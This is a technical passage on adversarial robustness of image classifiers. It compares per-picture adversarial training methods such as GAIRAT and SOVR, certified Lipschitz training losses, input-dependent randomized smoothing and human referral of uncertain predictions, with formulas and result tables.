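A class can look robust because the model never recognised it in the first place. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, attacked six models that compare two aerial or satellite images of a place and label what has changed. For each class, they measured the attack's success as a relative loss:

attack success = (clean score − score under attack) ÷ clean score

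On the SECOND dataset, the model HRSCD4 scored zero on water, trees and sports fields even without an attack. An attack could not lower these scores, so the attack success rate was 0%. The other five models lost 83% to nearly 100% of their scores on these classes.

A high rate can be just as misleading. On another dataset, LandsatSCD, HRSCD4 lost 73% of its score for buildings, more than for any other class. But its clean score for buildings was only 5.3 out of 100, so it lost less than 4 points.

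The ranking of classes also varied across models and datasets. On LandsatSCD, the class with the highest attack success rate was water for three models, buildings for two and farmland for one. On SECOND, buildings had the lowest rate for five of the six models, excluding HRSCD4's zeros. The consistent ranking of cats and cars on CIFAR-10 therefore does not predict which classes will be weak in another task. Yu and colleagues recommend interpreting each class's attack success rate together with its clean score and its frequency in the data.

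Chance can also make a class look weak when there are many classes and few test pictures of each. ImageNet has 1,000 classes but only 50 validation pictures per class. If a network's true robust accuracy were 60% for every class, the lowest-scoring class would still typically score about 38%. Testing that class on new pictures would show whether it is really weaker than the others.

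## Can a defence give each data point the protection it needs?

Changing the weight or budget of a whole class treats every picture of a cat alike, although some are much easier to attack than others. Several training methods therefore adjust the budget or the weight for each picture. When researchers tested these methods with strong attacks, most were less robust than standard adversarial training. Certified methods have had more success, partly because they can calculate how much protection each picture already has.

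### Why one budget suits few pictures

Standard adversarial training attacks every picture with the same budget, usually 8/255 for CIFAR-10. If a picture is already 20/255 from the boundary, more training on it adds little to robust accuracy at 8/255. The same budget can erase a faint object, but the network still has to learn the original label. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) suggest in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* that forcing large margins around pictures close to another class distorts the boundary and causes errors on clean pictures.

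*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) shows how demanding a single large budget can be. A ResNet18 can fit the CIFAR-10 training pictures perfectly after ordinary training, but after 100 epochs of adversarial training at 16/255, it still misclassified some of them even without an attack. The paper concludes that the network's limited capacity should go to the pictures that need it most.

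The usual loss already gives some extra weight to those pictures. If the network assigns the correct label a probability of 99% under attack, the loss is 0.01, and at 30% it is 1.2. But the paper argues that an adversarially trained network learns to prevent large losses, so the loss becomes a poorer guide to which pictures matter.

### A budget for each picture

Balaji and colleagues' method gives each training picture its own budget. According to *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023), the method raises a picture's budget by a constant factor after a failed attack and lowers it by a constant factor after a successful one. With a factor of 1.25, a budget of 8/255 becomes 10/255 in the next epoch if the attack fails and 6.4/255 if it succeeds.

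Balaji and colleagues report better clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with what they call a marginal drop in robustness. A drop is not surprising, because the rule lowers the budget both for pictures that no network could protect and for pictures that this network hasn't yet learned to protect.

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) works with the boundary distance directly. For each picture that the network classifies correctly, it uses this loss:

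loss = max(0, target distance − boundary distance)

If the target distance is 12/255, a picture 4/255 from the boundary adds 8/255 to the loss, and a picture 15/255 away adds nothing. Misclassified pictures get an ordinary loss instead. The program estimates the distance to the boundary with a search based on PGD.

### More weight for vulnerable pictures

Other methods keep one budget but let some pictures count for more. MART has a stability term like the one in TRADES, and gives it more weight when the network is less confident about the clean picture. GAIRAT, the method proposed in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, counts how many PGD steps a picture survives. If it survives κ of K steps, its weight is:

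weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(λ + 5 × (1 − 2κ ÷ K)))

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and λ is an adjustable constant. With λ = 0 and ten attack steps, a picture that the network misclassifies at once gets a weight of almost 1, one that survives five steps gets 0.5, and one that survives all ten gets about 1/22,000. The program then rescales the weights in each batch. MAIL, a similar method, bases its weights on the network's label probabilities under attack.

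GAIRAT's first results looked strong. At the end of training, a WideResNet trained with GAIRAT had 53.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, compared with 46.7% for standard adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was only about one point lower. The paper acknowledged that GAIRAT might not do as well against other attacks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 alone and multiplied the network's scores by 10 while computing the PGD attack. GAIRAT's accuracy under attack fell to 43.9%. The same change made PGD weaker against the standard network, whose accuracy rose to 52.6%. GAIRAT's lead of 7 points became a deficit of about 3 when each network was tested with the version of the attack that was more effective against it.

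Hitaj and colleagues attribute the false result to gradient masking caused by the weighting. Small differences between the scores could mislead PGD because, with more than two labels, the attack follows a mixture of the directions towards all the wrong labels, in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose "cat" scores 0.5, "dog" 0.4 and eight other labels 0. "Dog" then makes up only 16% of the mixture, although it is the wrong label with the highest score. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises its share to 87%, so the attack concentrates on the label it is most likely to reach.

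*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) compared these methods under AutoAttack. The table gives averages over three training runs of an 18-layer network, with a budget of 8/255. SOVR is the paper's own method.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | SVHN, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
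| Standard adversarial training | 81.6% | 48.0% | 45.6% | 23.7% |
| MMA | 85.5% | 37.2% | 41.0% | 18.4% |
| MART | 78.3% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 23.9% |
| GAIRAT | 78.7% | 37.7% | 37.6% | 19.8% |
| MAIL | 79.5% | 39.6% | 41.2% | 16.7% |
| SOVR | 81.9% | 49.4% | 48.5% | 24.3% |

MMA has the highest clean accuracy but loses about 11 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. GAIRAT and MAIL are worse than standard adversarial training in every column. MART is slightly better on SVHN and CIFAR-100 under attack, but worse on CIFAR-10.

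### Why weighting made networks less robust

Kanai and colleagues found that, after standard adversarial training, the margins of attacked training pictures formed two groups, one with small margins and one with large margins. After training with the methods that favour vulnerable pictures, nearly all the margins were close to zero. These methods did not enlarge the margins of the hard pictures, and they reduced those of the easy ones.

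A simplified model suggests why. If training could change a picture's scores directly, the usual cross-entropy loss would eventually give a margin of about:

margin ≈ log(number of classes × weight × training time)

The margin depends on the logarithm of the weight, so multiplying the weight by ten adds only 2.3 to the margin. Suppose a tenth of the pictures fail immediately and the rest survive all ten PGD steps. After rescaling, GAIRAT gives the hard pictures a weight of about 10 and the easy ones about 1/2,200. In the long run, the margin is 2.3 larger for the hard pictures and 7.7 smaller for the easy ones than it would be with equal weights.

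SOVR changes the loss instead of the weight. For the pictures with the smallest margins, it uses a one-vs-the-rest loss:

loss = log(1 + e^(−correct score)) + sum over wrong labels of log(1 + e^(wrong score))

This loss pushes the correct score up and every wrong score down. In the simplified model, it eventually produces margins twice as large as cross-entropy does, whatever the weights. In an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was 1.87. Gradients matter too, so Kanai and colleagues also compared margins with them. With SOVR, fewer pictures had margins that looked too small for the budget.

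SOVR improves robust accuracy modestly, by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 in the table and by 1.6 when training included a million generated pictures. Liang and colleagues suggest that a measure such as their Object Texture Intensity could help select vulnerable pictures for adversarial training. GAIRAT's results suggest that finding such pictures isn't enough, because training also has to enlarge their margins without making other pictures more vulnerable.

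### Do hard pictures cause overfitting?

The GAIRAT paper attributes robust overfitting to the easy pictures. As training continues, the network classifies more and more pictures correctly even when they are attacked. It keeps learning from these pictures, while the few vulnerable ones have little influence on training. Giving the easy pictures less weight lowered the error on attacked test pictures and raised it on attacked training pictures, as this explanation predicts. But the paper measured these errors with PGD, which overstated GAIRAT's robustness, so the evidence is weak.

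In a better test, Kanai and colleagues varied the share of pictures that received the one-vs-the-rest loss. Raising the share increased margins on the training pictures but also widened the gap between training and test robustness. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when only the hardest 40% of pictures received this loss. Pushing for larger margins on easy pictures therefore seems to increase overfitting.

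Hard pictures may contribute too if they have wrong labels, as in Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares. The GAIRAT paper suggests that a program could discard misclassified pictures far from the boundary as outliers. But its experiments gave all misclassified pictures large weights, so they don't show whether discarding outliers would help.

Friendly adversarial training gives the network an easier version of each hard picture, using the least damaging change that still makes the network wrong by a set amount. The GAIRAT paper compared the best network from this method with the best from standard adversarial training. Friendly training had higher clean accuracy (89.2% against 86.9%) but lower accuracy under the strongest PGD attack (46.1% against 51.3%). By the end of training, the two methods were almost equally robust, at about 46%. Removing hard pictures might work better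 if they have wrong labels, but could do harm if they are correct examples of something rare.

### Setting margins in certified training

A Lipschitz network calculates a certified radius for each picture in a single run, so training can adjust to each picture without relying on an attack. A method called GloRo, as Brau and colleagues describe it, adds an extra "abstain" label with this score:

abstain score = second-highest score + √2 × L × ε

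If "cat" scores 3.1 and "dog" 2.4 in a network with L = 1, a target radius of 1 gives "abstain" a score of 3.81. This is the highest score, so the network can't certify the picture at this radius. The network is then trained to score the correct label above "abstain".

This loss mainly pushes away the closest rival, which can change during training. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) reports that early in training on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, more than 30% of pictures had a different closest rival from one epoch to the next. On CIFAR-10, the figure was only about 10%. The paper's EMMA loss therefore works against all the rivals at once, and sets a separate radius for each:

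required radius = current certified radius against that rival, but at least 0 and at most ε

For the same picture, suppose "frog" scores 1.1. The current radius is 0.49 against "dog" and 1.41 against "frog", so EMMA requires a radius of 0.49 against "dog" and 1 against "frog". Before calculating the loss, it raises each rival's score by √2 times the radius required against it. "Dog" rises to 3.1, level with "cat", and "frog" rises to 2.5. The network can lower this loss by moving the boundary with "dog" further away. If a rival beats the correct label, the radius required against it is 0, so the network first learns to classify the picture correctly.

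In a network called LiResNet, replacing a TRADES version of the GloRo loss with EMMA raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10, from 37.3% to 37.8% on CIFAR-100, and from 28.8% to 30.3% on TinyImageNet. The gain grows with the number of classes, which supports the argument for treating all rival classes at once. But EMMA also changed the required radius, and this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from that change.

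EMMA stops demanding a larger radius once it reaches ε. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), the paper that introduced BRONet, goes further and almost removes a picture's influence when its margin is large. It argues that a network with a small Lipschitz constant can't give every picture a large margin, so training should spread the available margin sensibly. Its logit annealing loss is:

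loss = −T × (1 − p)^β × log p

Here p is the probability of the correct label after the program has subtracted a fixed amount from that label's score and divided all the scores by T. If β is 2, the factor (1 − p)^β reduces the loss to a quarter of its usual value when p = 0.5 and to a ten-thousandth when p = 0.99.

The table shows clean and certified accuracy without and with this loss, for networks trained without generated pictures.

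| Dataset and network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, medium BRONet | 80.5% → 81.2% | 68.9% → 69.7% | 56.3% → 55.6% | 42.7% → 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, large BRONet | 81.0% → 81.6% | 70.2% → 70.6% | 57.1% → 57.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 48.8% → 49.3% | 36.4% → 37.6% | 25.8% → 27.9% | 17.5% → 19.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the loss improves accuracy at 36/255 but reduces it at 108/255, as you might expect from a method that stops rewarding large margins. On ImageNet, it helps at every radius. It also helps at 108/255 on CIFAR-10 when a LiResNet is trained with generated images, raising certified accuracy from 53.1% to 54.2%. These gains are small, but they are proven, so a stronger attack can't reverse them as it did with GAIRAT.

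### Choosing the noise for each picture

Randomized smoothing usually adds the same amount of noise to every picture, which forces a choice between accuracy and large certified radii. A method such as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* could add more noise to a clear picture than to a faint one.

The standard proof doesn't allow the noise level to vary with the input, because it assumes that only the centre of the noise moves between the original and altered pictures. The earlier classifier returns B only between −0.5 and 0.5. At 0, noise with σ = 0.5 gives B 68% of the vote and a certified radius of 0.24. But if the rule for choosing noise switches to σ = 1 at a distance of 0.1, B's share there is only 38%, so the label changes well inside the certified radius.

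In high dimensions, a slight change in the noise level can invalidate a certificate. On a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, which varies by only about 0.35 between copies. Raising σ by 5% increases the typical length to 29.1. A base classifier that returned "cat" whenever the noise was shorter than 28.4 and "dog" otherwise would give "cat" about 97% of the vote at the lower noise level and only 3% at the higher one.

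Real classifiers are unlikely to behave like this, but a certificate based only on votes has to allow for it. Súkeník and co-authors proved a limit on how fast the noise level may vary between inputs. The calculation above shows why such a limit has to be strict for pictures. The length of the noise varies by a fraction of about 1/√(2d), which is 1.3% for CIFAR-10 and 0.2% for a standard ImageNet picture, so a much larger percentage change in σ makes the two sets of noisy copies easy to tell apart.

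A method can avoid the problem by keeping the noise level constant in a region around each picture. For example, one smoothed vote could choose among a few noise levels, and a second could choose the label. If the first vote certifies the noise level within a distance of 0.4, and the second certifies "cat" within 0.6, the final label is safe within 0.4, the smaller of the two distances. Both proofs then use fixed noise, but the system has to run two votes.

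### Referring doubtful pictures to a person

A deployed system can also use each picture's certified radius without any change to its training. It accepts the label if the radius meets a threshold, and otherwise abstains or asks a person. GloRo does this automatically with its "abstain" label.

LipNeXt, the large Lipschitz network from Hu and colleagues, classifies 92.7% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and certifies 81.7% as both correct and robust at 36/255. With that threshold, the system would refer between 11.0% and 18.3% of clean pictures to a person, depending on how many wrong labels also have small radii. At least three in five of the referred pictures would already have the correct label. With a threshold of 108/255, the system would refer at least 36.9% of pictures. It would also accept any wrong labels that have large radii.

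An attacker can alter a picture before the system sees it, so the certificate applies to the altered picture, not the original. If the threshold is at least as large as the attacker's budget, the attack still can't change a label that the system accepts, because the original is within the certified radius of the altered picture and the network gives both the same label.

This protection fails against an attacker who can make larger changes. Suppose a picture is 20/255 from the boundary and the attacker can change it by 60/255. The attacker could move it as far as 40/255 beyond the boundary, where the wrong label may have a radius above the 36/255 threshold. The system would then accept the wrong label with a valid certificate.

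Even within the budget, an attacker can cause extra referrals. A change of 36/255 can reduce a Lipschitz network's certified radius by at most 36/255, so a picture that starts with a radius of 72/255 will still pass. LipNeXt certifies 68.6% of pictures correctly at that radius. An attacker might therefore be able to send up to 31.4% of all pictures to a person, and the system would be safe only if people had time to check them.
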